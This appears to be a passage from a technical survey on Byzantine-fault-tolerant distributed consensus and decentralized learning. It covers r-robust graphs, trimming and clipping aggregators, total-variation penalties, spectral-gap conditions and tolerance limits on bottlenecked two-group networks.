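For Byzantine agents, the exact condition applies to the regular subgraph, which nobody knows in advance. A designer can instead make the whole graph (2F+1)-robust. Deleting the corrupted agents removes at most F links from each regular agent and lowers r by at most F, so the regular subgraph is still (F+1)-robust. This sufficient condition is sometimes stronger than necessary. With three Byzantine agents among ten, it would require a 7-robust graph, which is impossible with ten agents. But if the graph is complete, the regular subgraph is a complete graph of seven agents, which has the 4-robustness required for F = 3.

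### Why a cleverer rule would not help

*Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs* (Vaidya, Tseng and Liang, 2012) shows that the stalemate between the two groups is not particular to W-MSR. Its condition covers every rule under which agents remember only their current value, hear only from their neighbours and must stay within the regular agents' range.

They state the condition in terms of reduced graphs. A reduced graph is formed by deleting any set of up to f agents with all their links, then deleting up to f further incoming links at each remaining agent. The deleted agents represent the corrupted ones, and the further deleted links represent those from regular neighbours that an agent might wrongly ignore. Agreement is possible only if every reduced graph has exactly one source component, a group of agents that can all reach one another and receive nothing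 from outside the group. This component must contain at least f + 1 agents, so it always outnumbers the corrupted ones.

The two-group graph fails this test with f = 1. If we delete no agents but remove each agent's link from its partner, each group becomes a separate source, and neither can influence the other.

The reason is that an agent at 0 cannot rule out that its partner is corrupted. If the partner is corrupted, all the regular values the agent knows of are 0, and moving towards 1 could take it outside the regular range. Any rule that is safe in that case must leave the agent at 0, even when its partner is regular. The same argument holds for the agents at 1.

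The condition of Vaidya and colleagues is equivalent to the Byzantine condition in the table. Both require that, whichever agents are corrupted, the remaining graph is (F+1)-robust. LeBlanc and colleagues derive this condition for trimming, and Vaidya and colleagues show that it is also necessary for other local rules.

Agents can escape the stalemate if they know more than their neighbours' current values. If all agents know the whole graph and can relay messages along separate paths, and corrupted agents send everyone the same message, the network only has to stay connected after losing any 2F agents. The two-group graph of ten could then tolerate two corrupted agents. But such methods require a lot of computation, and agents in large networks rarely know the whole graph. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* describes the stronger condition on the graph as a trade-off for a tractable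 algorithm.

### Where the agents end up in training

In training, the agents should agree on a good model, not just on any model. Sundaram and Gharesifard, whose single-adversary theorem rules out exact optimality, also analysed trimming combined with gradient steps. *Fault-Tolerant Distributed Optimization (Part IV)* (Su and Vaidya, 2015) summarises the guarantee that if corrupted agents send everyone the same value, the regular agents agree on a value between the smallest and largest of their own minima.

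That range can be wide. Suppose eight regular agents have their minimum at 0, a ninth has its minimum at 9, and all the costs have the same curvature. The joint minimum is 1, but the guarantee allows any value from 0 to 9. Su and Vaidya note that this guarantee is no stronger than the one the agents would get by first finding their own minima and then running a trimmed consensus on them.

An attacker can exploit this freedom. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated 14 agents, with the best-connected one malicious. Under plain averaging, the malicious agent drove the others outside their starting range of 0 to 1. Under W-MSR, it could not push them outside that range, but it could still steer them to any value inside it by starting at that value and never changing.

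Su and Vaidya aim for a more informative guarantee. The regular agents should agree on a minimum of

Σ α_i h_i(x), summed over the regular agents,

where h_i is agent i's cost and the weights α_i are non-negative and sum to one. Equal weights would give the joint minimum. The quality of a result depends on how many regular costs have a weight above some positive threshold.

In the first part of *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization*, Su and Vaidya (2015) prove that, even on a complete graph, no algorithm can guarantee non-zero weights for more than R − f of the R regular costs. They also give algorithms that attain this number. In the simplest to describe, every agent broadcasts its entire cost function. For each candidate x, the agents discard the f largest positive gradients and the f most negative ones, and choose an x at which the remaining gradients sum to zero. With one corrupted agent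 among ten, this gives at least eight of the nine regular costs a weight of 1/10 or more. Another algorithm uses far fewer resources but guarantees a positive weight for only four of the nine.

In the previous section's example, nine agents have their minimum at 0 and one has its minimum at 10. At every point between 0 and 10, the algorithm discards the only negative gradient and one of the nine positive ones. The remaining eight sum to zero only at x = 0, so the algorithm returns 0. That is correct if the tenth agent is corrupted, but if it is regular, the joint minimum is 1 and the algorithm has discarded a regular agent's gradient.

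Su and Vaidya later extended this goal to arbitrary directed networks, assuming that every reduced graph has a source component. The two-group graph violates that assumption.

Agents can find the exact joint minimum, even if some of them are Byzantine, when their data overlap enough. In the second part of *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization*, Su and Vaidya (2015) let each agent hold a mixture of several underlying objective functions, so that no function belongs to one agent alone. With enough of this redundancy, the information that trimming removes at one agent is still available at others.

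BRIDGE, a method by Fang, Yang and Bajwa (2022), applies trimming to models with many parameters. Each agent trims and averages every parameter separately, then takes a gradient step. The convergence guarantee assumes that the network meets a reduced-graph condition and that the regular agents draw their data independently from the same distribution. With enough such data, all the regular costs have nearly the same minimum, so it matters little which of them get a low weight. If the agents' distributions differ, the weights matter more and the result can be far from the joint minimum.

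Trimming each parameter separately also weakens the safety guarantee. Suppose three regular agents hold the models (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The guarantee permits the model (0, 0, 0) because it is within the regular agents' range for every parameter, but it is not a weighted average of the three models. *Iterative Byzantine Vector Consensus in Incomplete Graphs* (2013) gives a condition under which agents agree on a weighted average of the regular agents' starting models, but it requires each agent to have at least (d + 1)f + 1 incoming neighbours for a model with d parameters and f Byzantine agents. With 1,000 parameters and one Byzantine agent, that is 1,002 neighbours, which is impractical for most networks.

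### Building r-robust graphs

An r-robust graph need not have many links. A complete graph of 2r − 1 agents is r-robust, and LeBlanc and colleagues prove that it stays r-robust as agents are added one at a time, each linked to any r existing agents. Consider two disjoint, non-empty sets of agents in the enlarged graph. If the new agent forms one of the sets by itself, it has r neighbours outside that set. Otherwise, because the old graph was r-robust, one of the sets contains an existing agent with at least r neighbours outside its set, and adding the new agent removes none of them.

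For r = 3, which is enough to tolerate one corrupted agent per neighbourhood, this method connects 100 agents with 295 links. Two groups of 50 with one link per agent between them have 2,500 links and are only 1-robust. The new agents may choose their neighbours freely. If they prefer agents that already have many links, they form a scale-free network, with a few large hubs and many sparsely linked agents.

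*Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (2024) and *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) address the harder problem of achieving the highest possible robustness for a given number of agents with the fewest links. The 2025 constructions also cover (r, s)-robustness.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested a minimal graph of this kind outside gradient-based learning. Seven language models, four strong, two weak and one adversarial, answered questions, scored their neighbours' answers and discarded up to three low-scoring ones before revising their own. On 100 mathematics problems, average accuracy after the last round was 53.1 per cent on the minimal graph, 54.1 on the complete graph and 55.0 on a random graph. On 30 commonsense questions, it was 66.7, 69.5 and 66.2 per cent, in the same order. With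 so few questions, these differences are too small to rank the graphs, but the minimal graph was at most about three points behind the best graph.

### Random graphs and the difficulty of checking

Networks that nobody designed may also be r-robust. In an Erdős-Rényi random graph, every pair of agents has a link with the same probability p, independently of all other pairs. Zhang and colleagues prove that such graphs become r-robust around

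p = (ln n + (r − 1) ln ln n)/n,

where n is the number of agents. This is also the threshold at which every agent has at least r neighbours and at which it takes the loss of at least r agents to disconnect the graph. In large random graphs, the three properties therefore appear almost together, and structures like the two groups become vanishingly rare.

For 100 agents and r = 3, the formula gives p = 0.077, or between seven and eight neighbours per agent. But the theorem describes the limit as n grows, and 100 agents are too few for it to be a close guide. At p = 0.077, an average of 1.6 agents have fewer than three neighbours, and one such agent is enough to prevent 3-robustness. At p = 0.12, the average drops to 0.03.

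Real networks are not always this random, since phones or sensors may have links only to devices within a certain range. Zhang and colleagues show that if such agents are spread along a line over a distance more than three times that range, r-robustness again coincides with ordinary connectivity. In two dimensions, the two properties can differ. For example, two tight clusters can lie just close enough that each agent reaches exactly one partner in the other cluster, which gives the two-group graph.

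An existing network is therefore worth checking, but this is hard. One pair of sets, such as the two groups, is enough to show that a graph is not r-robust, but no known method of showing that a graph is r-robust avoids an exponential search in the worst case. Ten agents have 28,501 pairs of disjoint non-empty sets, and 100 agents have about 2.6 × 10⁴⁷. Zhang and colleagues prove that the problem is coNP-complete for every r of 2 or more, so a fast method for all graphs would imply that P = NP, which most computer scientists consider false. Algebraic connectivity, an alternative criterion examined in a later section, takes only a standard eigenvalue calculation. Growing a graph by attachment avoids the problem, because the construction proves that the graph is r-robust.

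## Two groups joined by a single link: limiting each neighbour's pull

A dumbbell graph consists of two complete graphs joined by a single link, as when one undersea cable connects two continents. In the previous section, each agent had its own link to the other group, and trimming still kept the groups apart. On a dumbbell, the groups are barely connected even without a defence. With ten agents per group, mu2 is 0.17 and the spectral gap under Metropolis-Hastings weights is 0.0154, so plain averaging takes about 150 rounds to shrink the difference between the groups tenfold. If the groups hold different data, each can learn from the other only through the single link.

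### Removing outliers cuts the link

He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, trained twenty agents on such a graph without any corrupted agents. One group held the MNIST digits 0 to 4 and the other 5 to 9. Besides plain averaging, they tried three robust aggregators:

- The trimmed mean is the parameter-by-parameter trimming that BRIDGE uses.
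- The geometric median picks the point with the smallest total distance to the received models.
- MOZI keeps the neighbours' models that lie closest to the agent's own and that also do at least as well on a sample of its data.

With all three, the average model of the first group reached only about 50 per cent accuracy, the score of a model that can classify five of the ten digits. The agent at the end of the link receives nine models from its own group and one from the other. That one model was trained on different data, so it looks like an outlier beside the other nine.

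Small repairs did not help much on their own. Bucketing, which averages the received models in random pairs before passing them to the aggregator, lifted the trimmed mean above 50 per cent but improved the geometric median by only one point and MOZI hardly at all. A second link between the groups raised the spectral gap to 0.0286 and sped up plain averaging, but the three aggregators stayed at 50 per cent. All three exceeded 50 per cent only when bucketing and the second link were combined.

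Giving both groups the same mix of data doesn't always solve the problem either. He and colleagues tested the trimmed mean and the geometric median on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With both rules, averaging the models within a group gave over 80 per cent accuracy, but averaging all twenty agents' models gave less than 30 per cent, because the groups had settled near different local minima of the non-convex loss function.

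### Clipping instead of discarding

ClippedGossip, the method that He and colleagues propose, never discards a neighbour's model. After the local step and the exchange, each agent i does the following:

1. It computes the difference x_j − x_i between each neighbour's model and its own.
2. If the difference is longer than a threshold τ_i, the agent shortens it to τ_i and keeps its direction.
3. It multiplies each difference by the mixing weight W_ij and adds the results to its own model.

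In one line,

new x_i = x_i + Σ_j W_ij · clip(x_j − x_i, τ_i).

If no neighbour differs from the agent by more than the threshold, ClippedGossip computes the ordinary weighted mean. A corrupted neighbour can move the agent by at most its weight times the threshold, W_ij·τ_i, per round, whatever it sends. Suppose an agent at 0 has a threshold of 1, a regular neighbour at 1 and a corrupted neighbour at 1,000, and gives both neighbours a weight of 1/10. Each neighbour then moves the agent by 0.1. In the MNIST runs without attackers, ClippedGossip almost matched plain averaging, because the other group's model still crossed the link.

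The choice of threshold is a compromise. Suppose the agent's corrupted neighbours have a total weight of δ. They can move it by at most δτ per round, which favours a small threshold. But a small threshold also weakens the regular neighbours. One at a distance d greater than τ loses d − τ of its pull, which is less than d²/τ. Let D² be the sum of the regular neighbours' squared distances, each multiplied by its weight. The total error is then at most

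δτ + D²/τ,

which is smallest at τ = D/√δ, where it equals 2D√δ. He and colleagues use this threshold in their proof, with expected distances in place of actual ones.

### The condition on the spectral gap

The error per round is therefore proportional to the existing disagreement and to √δ. Let δ_max be the largest total weight of corrupted neighbours at any regular agent, which equals the local contamination rate if agents weight their neighbourhoods equally. Let γ be the spectral gap of the regular subgraph, calculated as if each regular agent gave its corrupted neighbours' weight to itself. One round of averaging multiplies the disagreement by at most 1 − γ, and the clipping error adds back up to c√δ_max of it, where c is a constant. The disagreement is sure to shrink only if

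c√δ_max < γ, or δ_max < γ²/c².

For training, He and colleagues prove that if δ_max is at most of the order of γ², the squared gradient at the regular agents' average model falls to the order of

δ_max · ζ²/γ²,

where ζ² measures heterogeneity as before. The costs need not be convex. If all regular agents have the same data distribution, ζ² is zero and so is this remaining error.

The condition is very strict on graphs with a bottleneck. On the dumbbell with ten agents per group, γ² is 0.00024, and the second link raises it to 0.00082. A single corrupted neighbour would typically have a weight of about 1/11, hundreds of times too large unless c is very small.

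The constants make the condition even stricter, because the proof of the training theorem needs δ_max to be at most γ²/10,240. Even on a complete graph, where γ is 1, the proof covers only about one corrupted agent in 10,000. He et al. write that clipping provably works with a gap γ of 0.35 and 10 per cent attackers, but with these constants that gap allows a corrupted weight of only 0.000012. They note that better inequalities would improve the constants.

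They also argue that no algorithm can cope with every bottleneck. Take two groups, A and B, of n agents each, with one link between them, and a corrupted agent with one link to each group. All agents in A hold 0. In the first scenario, B also holds 0, while the corrupted agent imitates a whole group that holds 1. In the second, B holds 1 and the corrupted agent imitates a group that holds 0. Group A receives the same messages in both cases, from one apparent group at 0 and another at 1. But the correct average is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so any algorithm must be off by at least 0.25 in one of them.

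This example proves that one corrupted agent at a bottleneck can be enough, but not that the limit has to be γ². The corrupted weight at the end of the link is about 1/n and the gap γ is about 2/n², so the weight is of order √γ, far above γ². He et al. nevertheless said their condition could not be improved. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, have since replaced it with one in which the tolerable weight is proportional to the algebraic connectivity.

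### What happened under attack

He and colleagues first tested agreement without training. Four regular agents, two starting at 0 and two at 200, had to agree on a value while two corrupted agents interfered. The researchers varied the gap γ and the corrupted weight δ_max separately by changing the link weights. ClippedGossip's final error rose almost in proportion to δ_max/γ², while the trimmed mean and the median had large errors even when δ_max was small and γ was large. The test supports the theory only loosely, because the researchers compared this ratio with δ_max alone and 1/γ² alone, not with other combinations such as δ_max/γ.

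They then trained on MNIST, with different data at different agents, on three graphs with two corrupted agents each:

| Graph | Regular agents | Spectral gap |
|---|---|---|
| Dumbbell, five regular agents per group | 10 | 0.043 |
| Small-world: a ring with each link rerouted at random with probability 0.15 | 10 | 0.084 |
| Torus: a 3 × 3 grid with its opposite edges joined | 9 | 0.131 |

On the small-world graph and the torus, the corrupted agents were linked to randomly chosen regular agents. They flipped labels, flipped bits or used one of two subtler attacks. In "a little is enough", the attacker sends the average of the regular models shifted by a small multiple of their spread. In inner product manipulation, it pushes slightly against the regular agents' average update. He and colleagues plotted the accuracies as curves but did not give the numbers. ClippedGossip did best under every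 attack on both graphs, followed by the geometric median, and all the aggregators generally did better on the torus.

These rankings come from single runs. The description of the torus is also wrong, because it gives each of the nine agents three regular neighbours, which is impossible since nine times three is odd. In a true 3 × 3 torus, each agent has four neighbours and the gap would be above 0.4, so the actual graph was probably sparser.

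Metropolis-Hastings weights give the dumbbell's published gap of 0.043 if each group has one corrupted agent linked to all five regular ones. He et al. tested thresholds from 0.1 to 10 on this graph. Accuracy was similar across that range under the bit-flipping, label-flipping and "a little is enough" attacks.

They also designed an attack for sparse graphs, called dissensus. The corrupted agent computes the combined pull of its target's regular neighbours and sends the target a model that pulls it the opposite way. At strength 1 this cancels the neighbours' pull exactly, so the target learns nothing from them in that round. The attack fails on a complete graph because the disturbances to different agents sum to zero, so plain averaging still gives the correct average.

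ClippedGossip did well against dissensus with one corrupted agent in six. He and colleagues also tested it on a dumbbell with eleven regular agents and up to three corrupted ones, and accuracy dropped sharply as they raised the corrupted weight to as much as 1/2 while keeping the gap fixed. At the highest weights, the average over all regular agents did worse than the average within either group, so the groups had effectively separated.

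Clipping cannot stop a corrupted neighbour from cancelling the pull that an agent receives across the link. Suppose the agent and the rest of its group are at 0, and its partner across the link is at 1. A corrupted neighbour with the same weight as the partner sends −1. Both values are equally far from the agent's, so clipping shortens their pulls equally at any threshold, and they cancel.

### Agreement without enough paths

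Clipping is more likely to work if the corrupted agents have no access to the link. He and colleagues tested this on a dumbbell of ten regular agents, with two corrupted agents that had no link to the two agents at the bridge. They summarise the trimming theory of the previous section as requiring at least b + 1 paths between any two regular agents when b agents are corrupted. Here b is 2, so the theory requires three paths, but only one joins the groups. The trimmed mean and the geometric median ignored the other group's model, as they had without attackers. ClippedGossip brought the groups to agreement under the dissensus attack, even though the groups' data differed.

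The path condition is a loose summary, since the two-group graph of the previous section has five separate paths between the groups and is still only 1-robust. But a dumbbell fails both tests. The result is compatible with the theorem of Vaidya, Tseng and Liang that no local rule can produce agreement on such graphs, because their theorem covers only rules that always keep agents within the range of the regular values. Clipping does not guarantee this. If all regular agents are at 0 and a corrupted neighbour sends 10, a clipped pull still moves the agent a little above 0. ClippedGossip gives up that guarantee in exchange for letting information through from the other group.

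The spectral condition also doesn't guarantee agreement in this example, because the corrupted weight is far above γ². So the experiment shows that agreement is possible under one attack, but other attacks could still prevent it.

### The threshold in the proof and the one in practice

The threshold D/√δ is impractical because, to compute D, an agent would have to know which of its neighbours are regular, and with that knowledge it could ignore the others. Yang and Ghaderi (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via Remove-then-Clip Aggregation*, raise this objection, as do Gaucher and colleagues. The agreement test with four agents used this threshold, so the defence had information that no real agent would have. The MNIST runs mostly used a fixed threshold of 1.

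For practical use, He and colleagues propose that each agent set its threshold by leaving out its most distant neighbours, up to a total weight of δ_max, and taking the square root of the weighted sum of the others' squared distances. They give no proof for this version. They describe this threshold as slightly smaller than the theoretical one, but it omits the theoretical threshold's division by √δ. With a corrupted weight of 1/6, this makes it about 2.4 times smaller, even if the agent leaves out exactly the corrupted neighbours.

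An agent at the end of the single link may well leave out the wrong neighbour when it sets its clipping threshold. A corrupted agent can send a model close to the group's own, which makes the partner across the link the most distant neighbour. The threshold then depends only on distances within the group, and it could shrink as the group converges until the two groups have almost no influence on each other through the link.

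Yang and Ghaderi prove a guarantee for a method that agents can run in practice, called remove-then-clip. Each agent removes its most distant neighbours up to a weight of δ_max, then clips the rest using a threshold computed from them. Agents need to know only an upper limit on the corrupted weight. The proof still requires δ_max to be of the order of γ², but its bound on the error per round depends on the most distant regular neighbour instead of a weighted average over all regular neighbours.

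Remove-then-clip was more accurate than ClippedGossip in every comparison on random graphs of 30 agents, with each pair linked with probability 1/2. With a neural network and ten corrupted agents, the gains were 26 per cent under inner product manipulation, 4 per cent under "a little is enough" and 35 per cent under dissensus. With five corrupted agents, they were 10, 5 and 13 per cent.

Such dense graphs do not depend on any single link. On a dumbbell, removing the most distant neighbour first would bring back the original problem, since that neighbour is usually the partner in the other group. The theorem avoids this only because it allows so little corrupted weight that the partner's weight exceeds the removal limit.

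### A fixed force from each neighbour

With clipping, a neighbour's pull grows with distance up to the threshold. An older approach gives every neighbour the same pull at any distance. Ben-Ameur, Bianchi and Jakubowicz (2013), in *Robust Consensus in Distributed Networks using Total Variation*, let each agent keep its own value x_i and have the network minimise

Σ_i f_i(x_i) + λ Σ |x_i − x_j|,

where the second sum runs over all links. This sum is the total variation, which comes from image processing, where it removes noise but preserves sharp edges. In a network, a sharp edge is a link whose two ends disagree, as they should if one end is corrupted.

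Peng, Li and Ling (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Stochastic Optimization over Static and Time-Varying Networks*, adapted the method to training on random samples of data. In each round, agent i computes

new x_i = x_i − η [g_i + λ Σ_j sign(x_i − x_j)],

with the sum over its neighbours. The sign is 1 if agent i's value is higher than its neighbour's and −1 if it is lower, so each neighbour pulls with a force of exactly λ. For larger models, the rule applies to each parameter separately. If two values are equal, the sign can be anything from −1 to 1, so a link between agents that agree can carry any force up to λ. Agents can therefore stay in agreement even though their own gradients pull them in different directions.

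Ben-Ameur and colleagues consider regular agents whose objective is to stay near their initial values, and stubborn agents that all send every regular agent the same false value. If λ is large enough for the regular agents to agree, the result moves by at most λ times the number of stubborn agents. In their simulation on a complete graph of 99 agents, the regular agents' average was 0.128 and λ was 0.05. One stubborn agent sending the value 10 moved the others to 0.178, whereas plain averaging would have moved them all to 10.

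### How much force the link must carry

How large λ must be depends on the graph. Suppose a dumbbell has m agents per group and a single parameter, and that at the joint optimum every agent in the first group has gradient g and every agent in the second has gradient −g. The gradients sum to zero, as they must at an optimum, but each group on its own would move away. For all agents to stay at the joint optimum, the pull from each agent's neighbours must cancel its gradient.

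Add up the forces on the first group. A link within the group pulls its two ends equally in opposite directions, so these links cancel. What remains is the group's total gradient, m times g, and the only force left to balance it comes from the link to the other group. That link must carry mg, and therefore

λ ≥ mg.

If λ is smaller, the groups drift apart until their gradients have shrunk enough for the link's pull to balance them. With k links between the groups, each joining its own pair of agents, λ only has to be mg/k because their pulls add up.

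This agrees with the condition Ben-Ameur and colleagues prove. The joint optimum solves the penalised problem if and only if, for every set of agents, the sum of their gradients is at most λ times the number of links leaving the set. On the dumbbell, this condition is hardest to meet for a whole group.

A corrupted neighbour also pulls with a force of λ, so once λ is large enough for the single link to hold the groups together, one corrupted neighbour can pull as hard as an entire group. The same is true of clipping with equal thresholds. In each round the group's local steps add up to mηg, and the link can offset at most W_ij·τ of this. A corrupted neighbour with the same mixing weight can pull by the same amount.

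This example uses the previous section's ten agents, whose costs have minima at 0 in the first group and 1 in the second. The joint optimum and g are both 0.5. A corrupted agent has one link to an agent in the first group and always sends −10. In the table, λ is the smallest value that would hold the groups together without an attack. The table also gives the value from the formula of Peng and colleagues, explained below.

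| Links between the groups | Smallest λ | λ from the published formula | First group settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.89 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| 5, one per agent | 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.40 |
| 25, all pairs | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The second group settles at 0.5 in every case. With a single link, the corrupted agent cancels the second group's pull, and the first group ends at 0, as if it had trained alone. A second link halves the damage, and one link per agent reduces it to a fifth of the single-link level. On that last graph, the groups reached a stalemate under trimming even without an attacker, while the penalty keeps the first group within 0.1 of the joint optimum even with one.

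Peng and colleagues give a sufficient value for λ, based on the incidence matrix of the regular subgraph, which records the two ends of every link. Its smallest non-zero singular value is the square root of mu2, so for one parameter their formula becomes

λ = √(R/mu2) · (largest gradient of any regular agent at the joint optimum),

where R is the number of regular agents. On the single-link dumbbell this is only 16 per cent above the exact value, but on the complete graph it is five times too high. The formula is safe because it allows for the worst arrangement of gradients. In a complete graph, no arrangement creates a bottleneck as severe as the formula assumes.

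Too large a λ is harmful because it also increases the pull of corrupted neighbours. In Peng and colleagues' bound, the squared error that remains after long training is proportional to λ² and to the sum, over regular agents, of the squared number of corrupted neighbours. Doubling the links between the groups halves the λ the groups need, which cuts this part of the bound to a quarter. The result requires strongly convex loss functions, so it doesn't apply to neural networks.

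Experiments by Peng and colleagues show the same trade-off. They trained a softmax classifier on MNIST over random graphs of 30 agents, where each pair was linked with probability 0.7. With three corrupted agents sending a constant false model, a larger λ brought the regular agents closer together but lowered their accuracy. At λ = 0 each agent trained alone. The researchers chose a different λ for each attack, between 0.001 and 0.02, which real agents could not do without knowing the attack in advance.

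The penalty was most useful when agents held different data. In one test, three agents held each digit, and the six with 8s and 9s were corrupted. All six copied one regular agent's model, so nine of the 30 models came from the same digit. Without the 8s and 9s, no method could exceed about 80 per cent accuracy. The penalty did almost as well as plain averaging, which this mild attack hardly harmed. The trimming methods, including BRIDGE, did worse because they favoured the overrepresented digit over others. But the many links kept the groups of agents holding each digit from being isolated, so these experiments did not test the large forces that a single link would require.

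## Two groups with many links: how many corrupted neighbours can be tolerated

In the two-group graphs so far, either each agent had one link outside its group or the whole group shared a single link. Gaucher and colleagues, whose work replaced ClippedGossip's spectral condition, studied a much better connected version that they call Two Worlds. It has two groups of 13 regular agents, and each agent is linked to the 12 others in its group and to 8 in the other group. Each regular agent also has up to b corrupted neighbours. How large can b be before the two groups can no longer reach agreement?

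The number of corrupted neighbours that can be tolerated depends on the algebraic connectivity of the regular subgraph, which is 16. If every agent in one group has the value 1 and every agent in the other has the value −1, each agent differs by 2 from 8 of its neighbours and by 0 from the rest, so the Laplacian multiplies its value by 16. All other patterns of disagreement have eigenvalues between 17.1 and 24.9, so the division between the groups is the weakest in the graph. With k outside links per agent instead of 8, the algebraic connectivity is 2k, however large the groups are.

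### Adding up differences

Gaucher and colleagues call their general method robust gossip. Each agent computes the differences between its neighbours' models and its own, and a robust rule F adds them up:

new x_i = x_i + s · F(x_j − x_i, for all neighbours j).

Here s is the communication step size, separate from the gradient step size η, and every link has weight 1. If F is an ordinary sum, the method is plain averaging with the doubly stochastic mixing matrix I − sL, which keeps the average of all the models unchanged. Applying a robust average to the models themselves does not preserve the overall average, and on a sparse graph it gives a biased estimate of it when the agents' data differ.

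Ideally, F would return the sum of the regular neighbours' differences and ignore the corrupted ones. Gaucher and colleagues grade a rule by a number ρ (unrelated to the eigenvalue ρ of the first section). The squared error of F must never exceed

ρ · b · Σ |x_j − x_i|², summed over the regular neighbours j.

A lower ρ means a better rule. The permitted error shrinks to zero as an agent's regular neighbours come to agree with it. Clipping at a fixed threshold, which He and colleagues used in most of their MNIST runs, doesn't meet this condition, because a corrupted neighbour can still influence an agent just as strongly after the regular agents have agreed.

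### The one-step bound

Let V be the sum of the regular agents' squared distances from their average, and let Q be the sum of squared differences across all links between regular agents. By the definition of mu2, Q is at least mu2 · V. The bound on one round of robust gossip follows from three facts:

1. Without errors, a round lowers V by at least sQ, provided that s is at most 1/mu_max, where mu_max is the largest Laplacian eigenvalue of the regular subgraph.
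2. The squared errors at all agents add up to at most 2ρbQ. The factor of 2 appears because each link contributes to the error at both of its ends.
3. An error does the most harm along the division that averaging closes most slowly. Even there, it offsets the fall in V by at most s/mu2 times the total squared error.

V therefore falls by at least sQ(1 − 2ρb/mu2), and replacing Q by its lower limit gives

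new V ≤ [1 − s(mu2 − 2ρb)] · V.

Averaging reduces disagreement in proportion to mu2, and corruption can offset up to 2ρb of that reduction. Progress is certain if 2ρb is less than mu2, which on the Two Worlds graph means ρb below 8.

To choose s, the agents need an upper limit on mu_max, which depends on the whole network. With Metropolis-Hastings weights they do not need this limit, because a step of 1/2 is always small enough. b is then the total weight of an agent's corrupted neighbours, and a corrupted neighbour cannot raise its weight above 1/(d_i + 1) by misreporting its number of links.

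### Clipping and trimming compared

The practical clipping rule that Gaucher and colleagues propose sets the threshold to the length of an agent's 2b-th longest difference. At most b of the 2b longest differences come from corrupted neighbours, so at least b come from regular ones. Clipping introduces error by shortening long regular differences, and each corrupted neighbour can add error up to the threshold. Because at least b regular differences reach the threshold, the total error is at most the summed length of the regular differences among the 2b longest. There are at most 2b of these, so by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the squared error is at most 2b times the sum of their squared lengths, which gives ρ = 2.

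If the threshold always caught exactly b regular differences, ρ would be 1, the best possible value. But to set such a threshold, an agent would need to know which of its neighbours are corrupted.

Geometric trimming discards the b longest differences and adds up the rest. On a complete graph this is the nearest-neighbour averaging of Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023). For every corrupted difference that the rule keeps, it discards a regular one that is at least as long. The error can therefore be up to twice the total length of the discarded regular differences, which gives ρ = 4 when squared. ClippedGossip with the threshold from its proof also has ρ = 4, because squaring the previous section's error limit of 2D√δ gives 4δD².

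A small example shows how close these guarantees are to the actual point of failure. Suppose all agents in the first group hold 0 and all agents in the second hold 1. An agent holding 0 then has eight differences of length 1 with its neighbours, all pointing towards the other group.

With trimming, the corrupted neighbours can send values just above −1, which give differences slightly shorter than 1 in the opposite direction. The agent then discards b of the eight regular differences and keeps all the corrupted ones, which leaves 8 − b differences pulling it towards the other group and b pulling it away. These balance when b = 4, and the groups move apart when b = 5.

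With the practical clipping rule, four corrupted neighbours cannot stop the groups from approaching each other, because the threshold stays at 1 and the eight pulls towards the other group outweigh the four corrupted ones. Five corrupted neighbours can stop the groups by sending the agent its own value. Only eight of the agent's differences are then longer than zero, so the tenth longest, which sets the threshold, is zero, and the agent clips every difference to zero.

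| Rule | ρ | Guaranteed on the Two Worlds graph | Smallest b that stops the groups in the example | Limit on the corrupted share of a complete graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping with knowledge of the corrupted agents | 1 | b < 8 | 8 | 1/3 |
| Practical clipping | 2 | b < 4 | 5 | 1/5 |
| ClippedGossip, threshold from its proof | 4 | b < 2 | 8 | 1/9 |
| Geometric trimming | 4 | b < 2 | 4 | 1/9 |

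On a complete graph, mu2 of the regular subgraph equals the number of regular agents, and b is the number of corrupted agents. The condition then limits the share of corrupted agents to 1/(2ρ + 1), as the conference poster *A Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (2025) notes.

W-MSR, the earlier trimming rule for single numbers, can handle seven corrupted neighbours on the Two Worlds graph, which is 8-robust. It discards high and low values separately, so corrupted values on one side cannot crowd out regular ones on the other. But it only guarantees that the regular agents will agree on a value within their range.

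The limits in the table assume that every message arrives. If agents wait for all their neighbours, a corrupted one can halt training by sending nothing. Gaucher and colleagues show that agents can instead go ahead without messages of total weight up to b, but this can as much as double ρ. For practical clipping on the Two Worlds graph, the guaranteed limit then falls from b < 4 to b < 2.

### Why no guarantee goes beyond half of mu2

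Gaucher and colleagues prove a limit on how much a better rule could improve on seven corrupted neighbours. They require a method to reduce the regular agents' mean squared distance from their starting average by some fixed proportion, whatever models the agents start with. This is a modest requirement, since agents that never communicate keep that distance unchanged. Once 2b reaches mu2, no method can guarantee this reduction on every graph with those values of mu2 and b.

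For the Two Worlds graph, the proof adds a third group of 13 agents, linked to each of the first two groups in the same way as those two are linked to each other. One of the three groups (A, B and C) is corrupted, and the regular agents do not know which. Whichever group it is, the other two form a Two Worlds graph, and each regular agent has 8 corrupted neighbours.

First, suppose A and B send 0 and C sends 1. If C is corrupted, all regular agents agree on 0. Their distance from the average is zero and has to stay zero, so the agents in A must not move. If B is corrupted instead, the agents in A receive the same messages, so they must again stay at 0, although the correct average is now 0.5.

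Suppose C is corrupted, A holds 0 and B holds 1. C sends 0 to A and 1 to B. Each regular group receives its own value from one group and a different value from the other, so by the first step neither moves. A and B never get closer, and knowing the whole graph would not help them, because the three groups are interchangeable.

Adding more agents to the groups does not help either. If each group has 1,000 agents and each agent still has 8 links to the other group, mu2 remains 16. Eight corrupted neighbours are then less than 1 per cent of an agent's neighbourhood, compared with 29 per cent in the groups of 13, but they can still imitate the agent's eight neighbours in the other group.

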